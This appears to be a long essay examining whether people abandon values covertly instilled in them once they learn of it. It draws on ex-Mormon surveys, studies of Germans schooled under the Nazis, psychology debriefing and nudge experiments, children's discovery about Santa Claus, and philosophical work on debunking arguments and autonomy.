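Part of the difference may come from the options each survey offered. Riess offered thirty reasons, as Religion News Service's *4 myths about ex-Mormons* (2019) explains, and divided church history into narrow topics. Someone troubled by Smith's whole career would have had to pick one of these topics or the statement about trust, which covered them all. The later survey had a single broad option for Smith's history. Someone who left over both the facts and the secrecy could honestly have chosen trust in Riess's survey,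 where it ranked near the top, and history in the later one, where it ranked first.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘Trust gap’ hounds the Mormon church, research shows* (2017) concluded from Riess's results that most former believers leave because they didn't hear the stories first from the church, rather than because of the stories themselves. The results don't support so strong a claim, because ranking third on a list of thirty doesn't make something the main reason for most people. Riess also told the newspaper that most of the top reasons were personal or social. Josh Coates, one of the researchers behind the 2023 survey, doubts that survey's list of reasons too. He compares it to asking divorced couples why their marriages failed, and thinks it shows only the answers former members prefer to give.

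The surveys also leave it unclear how much of their upbringing these people rejected. In the 2011 survey, 20% of the disbelievers still went to church every week, and those who gave more weight to studying history were slightly more likely to remain active. The B. H. Roberts Foundation's *2023 Current and Former Latter-day Saint Survey* (2024) found that former members cared much less than current members about loyalty, authority and purity, but still cared strongly about fairness and not harming people. The survey doesn't show whether their values changed before or after they left. If the change came first, the historical facts may have given them a reason to leave a church whose values they no longer shared.

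### Comparing hidden facts with facts told openly

To separate the effect of a fact from the effect of hiding it, researchers would need to vary each without the other. An invented example shows what they might find:

| Percentage who leave the church | Told in childhood | Find out at twenty that the church hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 20% | 25% |
| Damaging fact | 30% | 50% |

In this example, the damaging fact makes an extra 10 people in every 100 leave when the church is open about it, and hiding a harmless fact makes an extra 5 leave. If the two effects added up, 35 in 100 would leave after finding out that the church had hidden a damaging fact, but 50 do. The other 15 leave only because the fact was both damaging and hidden. Both the history and the dishonesty were necessary for them to leave, so asking them which one was the reason makes little sense.

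Real cases exist for most of the table, though nobody has collected the figures. In 2016 and 2017, a website called MormonLeaks published internal church documents that were mostly dull. An apostle's pay stubs suggested that the church's leaders could have earned more elsewhere. Riess thought the leaks made the church look good, although the church demanded the removal of one document. If secrecy alone drove people out, some members should have left over papers like these. A survey of members who had read them could have shown whether any did.

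The church's own disclosures are closer to an experiment. Starting in 2013, it published online essays about polygamy, race and other difficult subjects, and in 2015 it released photographs of a seer stone. M. Russell Ballard, one of its apostles, told religion teachers to know the essays "like you know the back of your hand". If concealment was the main problem, members who learned the history from the church should leave less often than those who discovered it themselves.

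Adults who read the essays are a poor test, because a fifty-year-old who learns about the seer stone from an official essay also learns that the church spent decades not mentioning it. Children who have heard the full story since they were small would be a better test, but they may be hard to find. The Salt Lake Tribune reported in 2017 that only a small percentage of members said they had read the essays, and that the church had left the essays out of that year's Sunday school manual for adults, although the course was largely about church history.

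In 2023, the B. H. Roberts Foundation divided current members into a committed majority and a more selective minority, and found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more committed than their parents' generation. This could mean that openness helped, but the comparison leaves out people who are no longer members. If doubters of that age have already left while older doubters stay for the sake of a marriage, the young would look more committed even if the essays had made no difference.

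People who had already left provide another test, though a weak one. In 2011, more openness about history was among the four changes that disbelievers most often said might bring them back. In the 2023 survey, ten years after the first essays appeared, fewer than 8% of former members had any interest in returning. Perhaps the facts had mattered more to them than the secrecy. But an institution that admits it hid something also confirms that it hides things, so the admission may not restore trust.

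How much of their religion people stop believing is another possible clue, because lost trust can spread to everything a church teaches, while a fact about the seer stone hardly bears on the existence of God. In the 2011 survey, 53% of the disbelievers had become atheists, agnostics or humanists, which seems to suggest a loss of trust. But the church had also taught them to accept or reject its claims together. Gordon B. Hinckley, then its president, said in 2007 that the church was "either right or wrong, true or false, fraudulent or true". A member who believed him could lose all her faith over one forged or mistranslated text without feeling deceived.

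## Finding out what happens when the shaping is exposed

Surveys of former Latter-day Saints can't show how many people learn of their church's secrecy and keep their faith. To find out, researchers would have to start with people whose beliefs someone deliberately shaped, make sure they learn about it, and count how many change their minds. Nobody has done this for a whole upbringing. The nearest substitutes include psychology experiments and studies of children who learn the truth about Santa Claus, and the largest comes from Germany after 1945.

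### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

From 1933 to 1945, the Nazi government taught children to hate Jews at school, in the compulsory Hitler Youth, and through books, films and the radio. In the fifty years after Germany lost the war, Germans heard from courts, teachers and newspapers that the Nazis' racial teachings were false and had led to mass murder. If exposing engineered beliefs reliably makes people drop them, the children of the Nazi years should have come to think much as other Germans do.

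Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, checked this with a national survey that asked people in 1996 and 2006 about their attitudes toward Jews. Their sample covers about 5,300 people from 264 towns and cities. They defined committed anti-Semites as people who answered at least 6 on a seven-point scale to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their victim status for financial gain.

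About 4% of all respondents met this definition. The rate was about 10% among those born in the 1930s, more than double the rate among people born in the decade before or after, and about three times the rate among those born after 1950. Education and other personal characteristics explain little of the gap. Milder prejudice was also more common among people born in the 1930s. Across seven questions, including how they would feel about a Jewish neighbor, they scored an average of 0.35 points higher than everyone else, who averaged 3.15.

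Men born in the 1920s are an exception, since committed anti-Semites are no more common among them than among other groups. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the keenest young Nazis volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

Older local prejudice made the schooling more effective. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties ran for parliament on an anti-Jewish platform. In the third of places where they did worst, a little over 2% of people are committed anti-Semites today, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they did best. According to the estimates, being born in the 1930s, and so growing up under the Nazis, raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about 4 percentage points in a town where these parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had won 10%.

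Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that children accepted Nazi teaching more readily when it matched what they had already heard. Relatives and neighbors in such towns may also have kept agreeing with the teaching after 1945, when schools no longer taught it.

This is good evidence that a value can outlast the public disgrace of the people who instilled it, but it isn't a test of concealed training, because the Nazis were open about their aims. The official handbook for Hitler Youth instruction devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. One arithmetic exercise, quoted in Voigtländer and Voth's *Taught to hate* (2015), had pupils work out what percentage of the German population were Jewish "aliens". Although children didn't know the teaching was false, they could hardly have missed that they were being taught it. The survey also didn't ask whether people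 felt manipulated, or by whom. Some may have thought that the real indoctrination began when the Allies took over the schools.

Nor do we know what these people believed in 1945. If 40% of them were committed anti-Semites then, three quarters of that group have since changed their minds, but if only 12% were, hardly any have. The survey shows that half a century of exposure didn't eliminate their anti-Semitism, but not how much exposure reduced it. People born in the 1930s also grew up with air raids, hunger and missing fathers, which may have affected their views, and the youngest were only six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth reply that prejudice forms early, and that Germans of that age later described being indoctrinated at five or six.

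### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Psychologists who deceive volunteers normally have to tell them the truth afterwards, in a debriefing. Each such experiment is a small case of concealed training followed by disclosure, and researchers can measure what the volunteers believe before and after it.

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 high-school girls and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task unfamiliar to them. The experimenters told each student at random that she had done well or badly, then explained that the feedback had been random. It is often debatable whether people should drop a belief when they learn where it came from, but these students clearly should have, because random feedback is no evidence of ability. Yet students who had been told they did well still had a higher opinion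 of their ability at the task than those who had been told they did badly. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, also continued to think the students given good scores were better at it.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, examined why beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. They gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones, and asked some participants to explain why this might be so. Then they revealed that the cases were fictitious. People tended to keep believing in the connection, and writing an explanation seemed to help the belief survive. Someone who has reasoned that bold people act faster in a fire can still rely on that argument after learning that the case studies were made up.

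The same could easily happen with an upbringing. Ruth met the youth group through her cousin, but after ten years in the church she has her own reasons for believing, such as prayers she thinks God answered. Finding out about the cousin doesn't refute those reasons.

In most of the more recent experiments, false information continued to affect people after an ordinary debriefing. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), researchers had people read a misleading blog article about remote work and then retracted it. Afterward, 364 of 876 participants still held a biased opinion. Stefanie Miketta's doctoral dissertation reports that people who received false, negative feedback felt worse and became more inclined to see hostility in others, and that these effects lasted a day or longer despite the debriefing.

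Debriefing works less well on politically charged claims. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed people false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, which raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who had a standard debriefing before answering, the increase was still 8.4 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Standard debriefings worked much better on trivial myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

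A more thorough explanation often succeeds where a standard one fails. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues told some students how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it, which generally removed the students' false view of themselves. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed students a video of a man stealing a wallet, then used leading questions to suggest he had stolen a camera. A week after a typical debriefing, some students still remembered a camera. In a second study, a debriefing that specified which details were false eliminated the effect.

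Clayton and colleagues had similar success with a full fact-check followed by a box that participants had to tick to affirm that they had seen false information. This improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale. But people who have just ticked such a box may not want to contradict themselves a minute later, and the researchers wonder how sincere and lasting the change was. *Debriefing works*, a study of fake news stories, provides better evidence that such a change can last. A week after a detailed debriefing, people believed the stories less than before, and most of those who still "remembered" the events no longer thought they had happened.

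Researchers disagree about how well corrections work in general. A 2023 meta-analysis pooled earlier studies covering more than 60,000 people and concluded that attempts to correct misinformation about science had, on average, failed. Critics did a new analysis and concluded that corrections are effective. Chan and Albarracin (2025) responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The original estimate was a small improvement, with a margin of error that ran from slightly harmful to moderately helpful, so it did not rule out that corrections help.

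These experiments all concern beliefs about facts. Correcting a belief about a wallet is fairly simple because there is a right answer, but Ruth can't decide whether to go on valuing her congregation just by checking facts. The experiments also give people little reason to be angry. The deceiver is a stranger, the lie lasts an hour, and Greenspan and Loftus cite evidence that people particularly enjoy experiments that involve deception. Of the 389 students who completed both sessions of their first study, only nine withdrew their consent after the debriefing. The experiments therefore show that exposing a deception often has less effect than it should when people aren't very upset, but they can't show what effect betrayal by a parent would have.

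### Telling people about a default

Other experiments test defaults, which are closer to shaping choices than to planting false beliefs. A default is what happens if a person does nothing, such as being enrolled in a pension plan unless they opt out. It is one kind of nudge, which steers people by arranging their choices without forbidding any. The philosopher Luc Bovens suspected that nudges "typically work best in the dark".

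*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this on Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form telling doctors what treatment to give someone who is dying and can't speak. The researchers had already ticked the answers that favored comfort on some forms and those that favored prolonging life on others. Some participants learned about the ticks before they started. Others learned only after finishing, and then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

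| When participants made the choice | Comfort ticked in advance | Prolonging life ticked in advance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Again on a blank form, after learning of the default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The last row is the closest to the concealment claim, because these people had chosen under a hidden influence, found out about it, and could easily choose again. About two thirds of the influence remained. Nearly all of the change came from people whose forms had favored prolonging life, while the proportion choosing comfort hardly changed among people given the other forms.

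The default did not affect answers to the more general question of whether comfort or a longer life mattered more. Over three quarters of participants chose comfort whichever form they had. So the default mostly influenced decisions on which people had no firm view, such as whether to have dialysis. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people may not have cared enough to reconsider these decisions, may have wanted to be consistent, or may have come to see the sense in the ticked answer.

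Later research also suggests that disclosing a nudge does little to weaken it. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage is doubtful because some disclosures had also asked participants to help the researchers, and two of the three corrections for unpublished results removed the advantage, though the third made it larger. But the analysis found no sign that disclosure weakened nudges or made people feel noticeably more threatened or annoyed.

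The evidence is narrow, since 103 of the 117 results concern defaults and only two of the experiments took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. Most of the disclosures also accompanied the nudge, like a sign in a shop explaining why the fruit is at the front, so they didn't reveal something that had been hidden from people.

Loewenstein's experiment has a less obvious weakness. The disclosure explained that other participants had received the opposite default. The researchers think this made their test stricter, because nobody could mistake the default for a recommendation. But it also meant that nobody was trying to push participants toward a particular way of dying, so they had no manipulator to resent.

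### How children take the news about Santa Claus

Millions of parents deceive their children about Santa Claus. They fake evidence, enlist other adults, and often use the story to encourage good behavior. Almost every child finds out, so this is a rare case in which researchers can study the discovery of a deception without having to search for the few people who discovered it.

*Encounter with reality* (Anderson and Prentice, 1994) reports interviews with 52 children who no longer believed in Santa Claus. The children had generally worked out the truth for themselves at about seven, and most of their reactions were positive, though their parents were sad.

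Mills and colleagues found more mixed results in *Debunking the Santa myth* (2024), a study of 48 children aged 6 to 15 and 383 adults. Participants had stopped believing at about eight on average. Most said that what others told them had contributed, and some said they had noticed something odd or reasoned it out. *When Kids Learn the Truth About Santa, Anything Can Happen*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a child and some cousins who sprinkled flour by the fireplace to catch Santa's footprints. Their parents avoided the trap, but the children later caught them filling the stockings.

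About a third of the children and half of the adults recalled some negative feelings. According to the McGill article, a third of the children had been sad and one in six angry, but nearly half had been happy, some because they had been right and others because they could now keep the secret from younger siblings. Bad feelings generally didn't last long, although a few children had them for up to a year. They were more common when parents had promoted Santa more heavily. Adults who remembered only bad feelings tended to have found out when they were older, suddenly, and from someone else.

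The figures on trust are less certain. Prospect's *The Santa Claus delusion* states that 75% of the children in the 1994 study didn't stop trusting their parents, while Motherly's *Discovering the truth about Santa not as damaging to kids* attributes nearly the same figure to the 2024 research. In another survey, reported by the sceptics' website The NESS (2018), 56% of respondents said believing in Father Christmas hadn't affected their trust in adults, and 30% said it had. A sizeable minority therefore seems to lose some trust, at least for a while. The doubt occasionally spreads to other beliefs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Telling the truth about Santa Claus* describes a girl who learned the truth on the way to Sunday school and asked on the way home whether God was real.

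Everyone in these studies stopped believing in Santa, which was unavoidable once they learned that their parents filled the stockings. Whether they kept the custom is more informative. The vast majority of both children and adults told Mills and colleagues that they would celebrate Santa with their own children or already did, even though the people they trusted most had elaborately deceived them and some had been angry about it.

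Santa shows that people can discover a deceit, mind it, and keep the values that came with it. That doesn't mean people forgive concealed training in general. Other families tell the same lie about Santa, the child gets presents out of it, and most parents expect to admit it eventually, whereas Ruth's parents had no plans to tell her about the cousin.

### Pressure, defiance and parental lies

Psychologists have a well-known reason to expect the opposite result. In 1966 Jack Brehm proposed that when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they want to restore it, often by doing what the other person doesn't want. He called this reactance. If discovering concealed training feels like such a threat, we would expect people to turn against the values it was supposed to produce.

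Defaults can provoke reactance. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) compared people who had no default with people who learned that a default contradicted what they wanted. The second group reported much more reactance, which statistically accounted for their greater interest in learning how to record their own medical wishes. Average results may hide such reactions, because people who already want what the default gives them have little to resist.

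Studies of teenagers point the same way. In *Rebels With a Cause?* (2015), Stijn Van Petegem and colleagues found that adolescents who saw their parents as controlling were more inclined to reject their parents' requests and do the opposite. Defiance can also make parents stricter, so this doesn't prove that control causes defiance. The researchers therefore also asked teenagers to imagine a mother making a request in either a controlling or a supportive way, and those who imagined the controlling mother expected to feel more resistance. This is better evidence about cause, although teenagers may respond differently to their own mothers.

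However, controlling parents rarely hide what they want. A girl whose mother threatens to take her phone away unless she comes to church knows she is being pressured. She is defying pressure that she can feel, and her mother might have avoided that defiance by being more devious. So these results support the claim about concealed training only if discovering hidden pressure feels as bad as being under open pressure. It might feel worse, because the person has also been fooled, or milder, because the pressure is already over.

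Teenagers can also defy a parent without rejecting the parent's values. A teenager who stays out until three because her father said midnight may agree with him about nearly everything else. In Pew's survey, children from the most religious homes were the most likely to stay in the faith they were raised in.

A study by Peipei Setoh and colleagues (2020) looks more directly at deceit. They asked 379 young adults in Singapore how often their parents had lied to them in childhood and how often they now lied to their parents. According to a press release quoted in Skepchick's *Should We Lie to Kids about Santa?*, children whose parents lie to them "subsequently lie more as adults and face adjustment difficulties".

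The study surveyed participants only once, so it doesn't support the word "subsequently" in the press release. A young man who is on bad terms with his parents may both lie to them more and remember more of their lies. Parents who lie a lot may also pass on a genetic tendency to lie, or may be under stresses that would have harmed their children anyway. Even if parental lying does cause these problems, the study didn't measure whether participants had given up what their parents taught them, and people who grow up to lie as their parents did have, if anything, taken after them.

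Better evidence for the claim comes from people who say they left because of manipulation, including some of the former group members and Latter-day Saints described earlier. They show that exposure can lead to rejection. The remaining question is why it did for them but does not for so many others.

### Conditions that make exposure matter

Whether a value survives exposure depends partly on what else supports it. Belief in Santa depends on a single story and ends when the child learns that the story is false. The firefighter theory lasted because people had thought of reasons for it, and Nazi teaching seems to have lasted best where the neighbors had agreed with it all along. By this reasoning, finding out about the cousin would threaten Ruth's faith most in her first months with the youth group, before she had other friends there and arguments of her own.

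If the Santa results apply more widely, people would be more upset to learn of concealed training late, suddenly and from someone else. Someone who discovers it at forty could then be angrier than a teenager but less likely to change their values. That would help explain how people can be furious with their parents and still go to the church they were raised in, although no study has followed both reactions in the same people.

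It also matters whether the shaping pushed someone away from what she already wanted. The people who changed their answers on the second medical form had mostly received a default that favored prolonging life, the less popular choice. Chew's participants also reacted against defaults they disagreed with. If Ruth learns about the cousin when she is living with Daniel and tired of disapproving looks, the discovery gives her a reason to do what she was already inclined to do. If she learns about the cousin when she is happily married to a deacon, she may tell it as a funny story. Exposure would then cause departures mainly among people whose desires or friends were already pulling them away.

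What people learn matters too. People who are told only that they were deceived often keep the false belief, and the debriefings that worked explained which claims were false or how the false impression had formed. A child who finds one letter about her cousin learns much less than one who finds a diary describing how her parents chose each friend and book, and what they hoped she would come to believe as a result. The child with the diary could go through her beliefs and ask which she would have reached by herself.

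The other person's motive is probably the condition that matters most, and researchers have tested it least. Experimenters deceive people for the sake of science and then apologize, and parents lie about Santa to make Christmas more fun. Recruiters for exploitative groups want the recruit's money or labor, and former members of such groups are the people who most often cite manipulation as a reason for leaving. But they differ from laboratory volunteers in many other ways, so the comparison proves little. A better experiment would tell one group that doctors had chosen the default on a medical form to spare patients pain, and another that an insurer had chosen the same default to save money. If the second group changed their answers far more often, what Ruth does about the cousin may depend on whether her parents sent him because she was lonely or because her father was afraid of losing customers.

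## Deciding whether a value's origin is a reason to drop it

People often keep what someone secretly taught them even after they find out, but they may be wrong to do so. For example, the students who judged suicide notes kept trusting their scores after learning that the scores were random. A more careful reasoner would have stopped trusting them. If such a reasoner would also drop any value that others had secretly instilled in her, we couldn't reliably predict her behavior from that of ordinary people.

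An origin argument is an argument that a person should doubt a belief or value because of how she came to hold it. People often make such arguments casually, as when someone tells a socialist that he only thinks that way because his parents did. Philosophers have mostly studied origin arguments about beliefs, which are easier to assess than those about values because a belief can be false.

### The philosopher who chose Oxford

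In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of his Gifford Lectures, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls choosing Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961 because leaving Montreal for Europe sounded more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to divide truths into analytic ones, which are true because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, denied that anyone could sort truths this way. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided that they failed.

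He also noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly sided with Quine. He couldn't believe this was a coincidence, so he had to admit that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. That disturbed him, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Cohen thought that religious and political upbringings raise the same problem. He imagines identical twins, separated at birth, who meet at twenty. One is a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic, and each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's views if they had swapped homes. His argument has three premises:

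- It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than another when you know you lack good reason to.
- You lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival view.
- Many people can see that they hold an inherited belief because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds than the other side.

The conclusion is that these inherited beliefs are irrational. Cohen found the premises hard to fault but the conclusion hard to accept, and he was not sure whether the argument was sound. One might reply that a Catholic has heard deeper arguments for Catholicism than any outsider has, because a community knows the best case for its own view. Cohen pointed out that a Presbyterian has also heard deeper arguments for her view.

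Nobody deceived Cohen, and the twins' parents may have been completely open. If the argument works, it works against an ordinary religious upbringing as well as a covert one. Anyone who thinks concealment gives a person an additional reason to drop a belief needs to explain why.

### Why having been taught something is not enough

Being taught a belief is not in itself a reason to drop it, or you would have to give up the multiplication table. Cohen argues that a belief's origin should trouble a person only when she can find nothing except upbringing to explain why she believes one thing and someone else believes another. A man who grew up believing that the Earth is round would have believed it flat if flat-earthers had raised him, but this needn't worry him, because he can point to overwhelming evidence that it is round.

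Even with this limit, the argument applies to many beliefs. Cohen's Oxford case shows that dry theoretical opinions, and many casual everyday beliefs, can owe as much to where a person studied as religious and strongly political convictions owe to upbringing. Cohen considers the suggestion that rational people should abandon those convictions because of their origin. Someone who applied this reasoning consistently would have few opinions left.

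The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers the baby's name is Owen. If Ruth believes her church opened in 1840 because her mother, who has read the parish records, told her, she has no reason to be embarrassed about where she got the idea.

White also suspected that worries about origins get their force from disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that clever, well-informed people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion, and how he chose a university gives him no further reason for doubt. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that the worry can arise without disagreement. If a dictator has brainwashed an entire country, nobody there will dissent, but a citizen who discovers the brainwashing has good reason to doubt her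 beliefs. This seems right, and it matters for closed communities, where a child may never meet anyone who disagrees with her parents.

### Good reason to think oneself mistaken

Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Almost every belief has irrelevant influences, so she asks what makes some of these influences a problem. In her main example, you take part in an experiment, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. Then the experimenters email to say they used subliminal images to push half the participants toward a particular reading of the data, but they won't tell you which half you were in.

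You now know there is about a 50% chance that the experimenters primed you with these images, which you couldn't have noticed at the time. Suppose unprimed people read such data correctly 90% of the time and primed people only 50% of the time. If you were 90% confident before the email, you should now be about 70% confident, the average of the two. You can't get back to 90% by reasoning that pet therapy obviously works and that you were lucky to see it, because the email gave you reason to doubt your judgement about pet therapy. The experimenter knows only that someone might conceivably have primed her too, which is true of everyone and no reason to worry.

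Vavova's principle is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led you to it. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, and he still thought so after studying at Oxford. Since the two schools produced opposite beliefs, at least one was leading its students to a false belief, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. So he should have become less confident. If Harvard's Quine had been magnetic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a bore, Cohen could have suspected that Harvard's students were more likely to follow their teacher uncritically, and he might have kept his belief.

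Some philosophers reject this whole approach. Ronald Dworkin held that someone who has good reasons for a belief may consider herself lucky that her upbringing led her to them. Vavova answers that someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should surely doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine.

The principle helps explain how concealment can add reasons for doubt. When Ruth learns that her parents moved her out of a class to keep her from a teacher who criticised the church, she has independent reason to think she has heard only one side. When she learns that her father went to church for his business, she can no longer treat his apparent conviction as evidence, because he would have taken her there whether or not the creed was true. Finding out about the cousin may hurt more than either discovery, but it gives her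 less reason to doubt the creed if she would have met the youth group's arguments anyway.

A stricter principle would require people to revise any belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Vavova rejects this because nobody could meet it. To prove your general reliability, you would have to set aside everything you believe, leaving you nothing to reason with. She reasons similarly about an imaginary version of Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. He can't evaluate the distinction without relying on it, so her principle doesn't require him to revise his belief in it.

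This has the awkward implication that a person whose parents built her entire outlook on one doctrine would have less reason to revise it than someone with a patchier education. In practice, few people are in this position. Ruth, for example, can read her father's accounts and see what he was up to without relying on the creed.

A person can also doubt a belief's origin without dropping the belief. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases" in which learning of an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the person then has a reason to investigate further. Ruth could reasonably respond to the news about the class by reading what the teacher had been saying.

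### Values and Christman's test

Values are harder to assess in this way, since it isn't always clear what it would mean to be mistaken about one. The political theorist Brian Barry put a borderline case to Cohen. Two people see the same play and agree about its virtues and faults, but disagree about how good it is because they care about different things. Barry saw nothing irrational in this. Cohen replied that it depends on how they explain the difference. If each thinks he is the better judge, they can comfortably go on disagreeing, but if both attribute the difference to their backgrounds, persisting becomes odd.

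The philosopher Alfred Mele says a person values something if she is drawn to it and believes it is good. That suggests treating the two parts separately. Vavova's principle can apply to the belief that churchgoing is good, but Ruth's enjoyment of hymns can't be false, whoever first took her to the choir. She may still wonder whether the enjoyment is really hers. Philosophers treat this as a question of autonomy, or self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, they widely agree that brainwashing undermines autonomy but disagree about why.

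John Christman's influential proposal, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), starts from the fact that nobody is self-made, so outside influence alone can't make a value any less a person's own. Values that fit together aren't necessarily a person's own either, because a skilled manipulator could instil a coherent set and keep it coherent for a lifetime. The philosopher Robert Young had suggested that a desire is a person's own if she still identifies with it after learning where it came from, but Christman objects that severe conditioning could control that reaction too.

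He therefore looks at how the desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his conditions in full. Under these conditions, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, such as hypnosis or exhaustion. She must also be at least minimally rational and not be deceiving herself.

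Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, extends the test from desires to values and character traits, and admits two weaknesses. First, accidental factors can affect what someone would have done in an imaginary situation. Second, a person may feel differently about a trait and about how she acquired it. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. He later changed the test, and now asks whether the person would feel alienated from the value after careful reflection on an accurate account of its history.

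### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known example, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two equally talented philosophers. Ann works extremely long hours and loves it, and she came to value work this highly in the ordinary way. After careful thought, Beth prefers a life with more in it than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as happy about it.

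Most people feel that Ann's devotion to work is more her own than Beth's, even though both women now want and approve of the same things. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) explains that Mele attributes the difference mainly to the fact that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her own values, and to her resulting practical inability to shed the new ones. Ann's values developed through that capacity, so the same value can be her own without being Beth's.

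Mele thinks control over a value matters later on as well as at the start. Weimer recounts Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately addicts herself to heroin to study the experience. When she decides that the experiment has become too dangerous, she can't get rid of the craving.

The brainwashed Beth is also a problem for Christman's later test. If she discovers what the dean did and asks herself whether she minds, she will judge by the values the brainwashers gave her, and may conclude that he did her a favor. Weimer raises the same objection in general form: a person's present psychology determines how she would react. So if a person keeps a value after discovering its origin, that doesn't prove the value was her own.

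It also doesn't follow that Beth should drop a value that isn't her own. In another version of the story, the manipulation turns her into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that if she then maliciously hurts someone, we could reasonably blame her, because her action shows real ill will whatever its origin. Harry Frankfurt similarly holds that people can be responsible for acting on implanted desires if they endorse them. Even if Talbert and Frankfurt are wrong about blame, the viciousness of Beth's new values gives her an excellent reason to give them up. If the brainwashers had instead made a cruel man kind, the fact that they implanted his kindness would not be a good reason for him to become cruel again.

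The brainwashers erased values that Beth had thought through, and they bypassed her mature judgment. A seven-year-old has far fewer such values and much less judgment, so it is harder to say what covert shaping takes from her. As an adult, she might say that it took away the chance to develop other values, but an open upbringing would have ruled out many of those too.

### Distrust of the process

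In an online discussion about changing the desires of people and AI systems, Steven Byrnes remarked that most people don't mind if their desires change, within limits. Nobody wants to be brainwashed, and young radicals sometimes tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative. A commenter replied that people who resist such changes mostly distrust the process, and care less about how large the change is or which values it affects. In the commenter's experience, people often welcome a change they would have refused if told about it beforehand, once they see that the process serves what they care about.

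Byrnes's examples fit this fairly well. He is happy for marriage and parenthood to alter his personality, but terrified of using tobacco to help him focus, because he might become addicted. Having children probably changes a person far more than smoking does. The young radicals fit less well, since growing older is an ordinary process and they seem to object to where it leads. Perhaps they suspect that they will change their minds because they have a mortgage rather than because of an argument. Both men offer impressions rather than data, but the commenter's view suggests that anyone who discovers concealed training could sensibly ask whether the process served anything she cares about.

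### A child steered toward honesty

Suppose Nora lies a lot at seven, and lectures don't help. Her parents start staging lessons for her. They leave a colleague's purse in the park for her to find, and ask the colleague, whom Nora has never met, to be delighted when she returns it. They get an uncle to tell boastful lies at family dinners and make sure everyone sees through them. At twenty-three, Nora hates lying. Then she finds the notebook in which her mother planned it all.

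By Vavova's principle, Nora should revise some of her beliefs, including her long-held belief that liars usually get caught. If her parents staged twelve of the fifteen exposed lies she remembers from childhood, she has only three real examples, and she can't remember the lies that nobody noticed. But the notebook gives her little reason to doubt that lying wrongs people. Parents with very different methods teach this, mostly openly, and there is no rival university whose graduates think that deceit is fine. If Nora also believes that people must never lie, even to spare someone's feelings, plenty of thoughtful people disagree with her. Cohen's problem then applies again, and it would apply equally if her parents had taught her this openly.

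Christman's original test is harder to pass. If Nora had paid attention at seven to what her parents were doing, she would probably have resisted, since children hate being tricked by adults, and the purse would have taught her nothing. That would count against her honesty being her own, even if she now loves being honest and dislikes only the method. By his later test, her honesty is her own if she can read the whole notebook without feeling alienated from her honesty. The later test seems a better guide for a woman of twenty-three, although her parents helped shape the mind she judges with.

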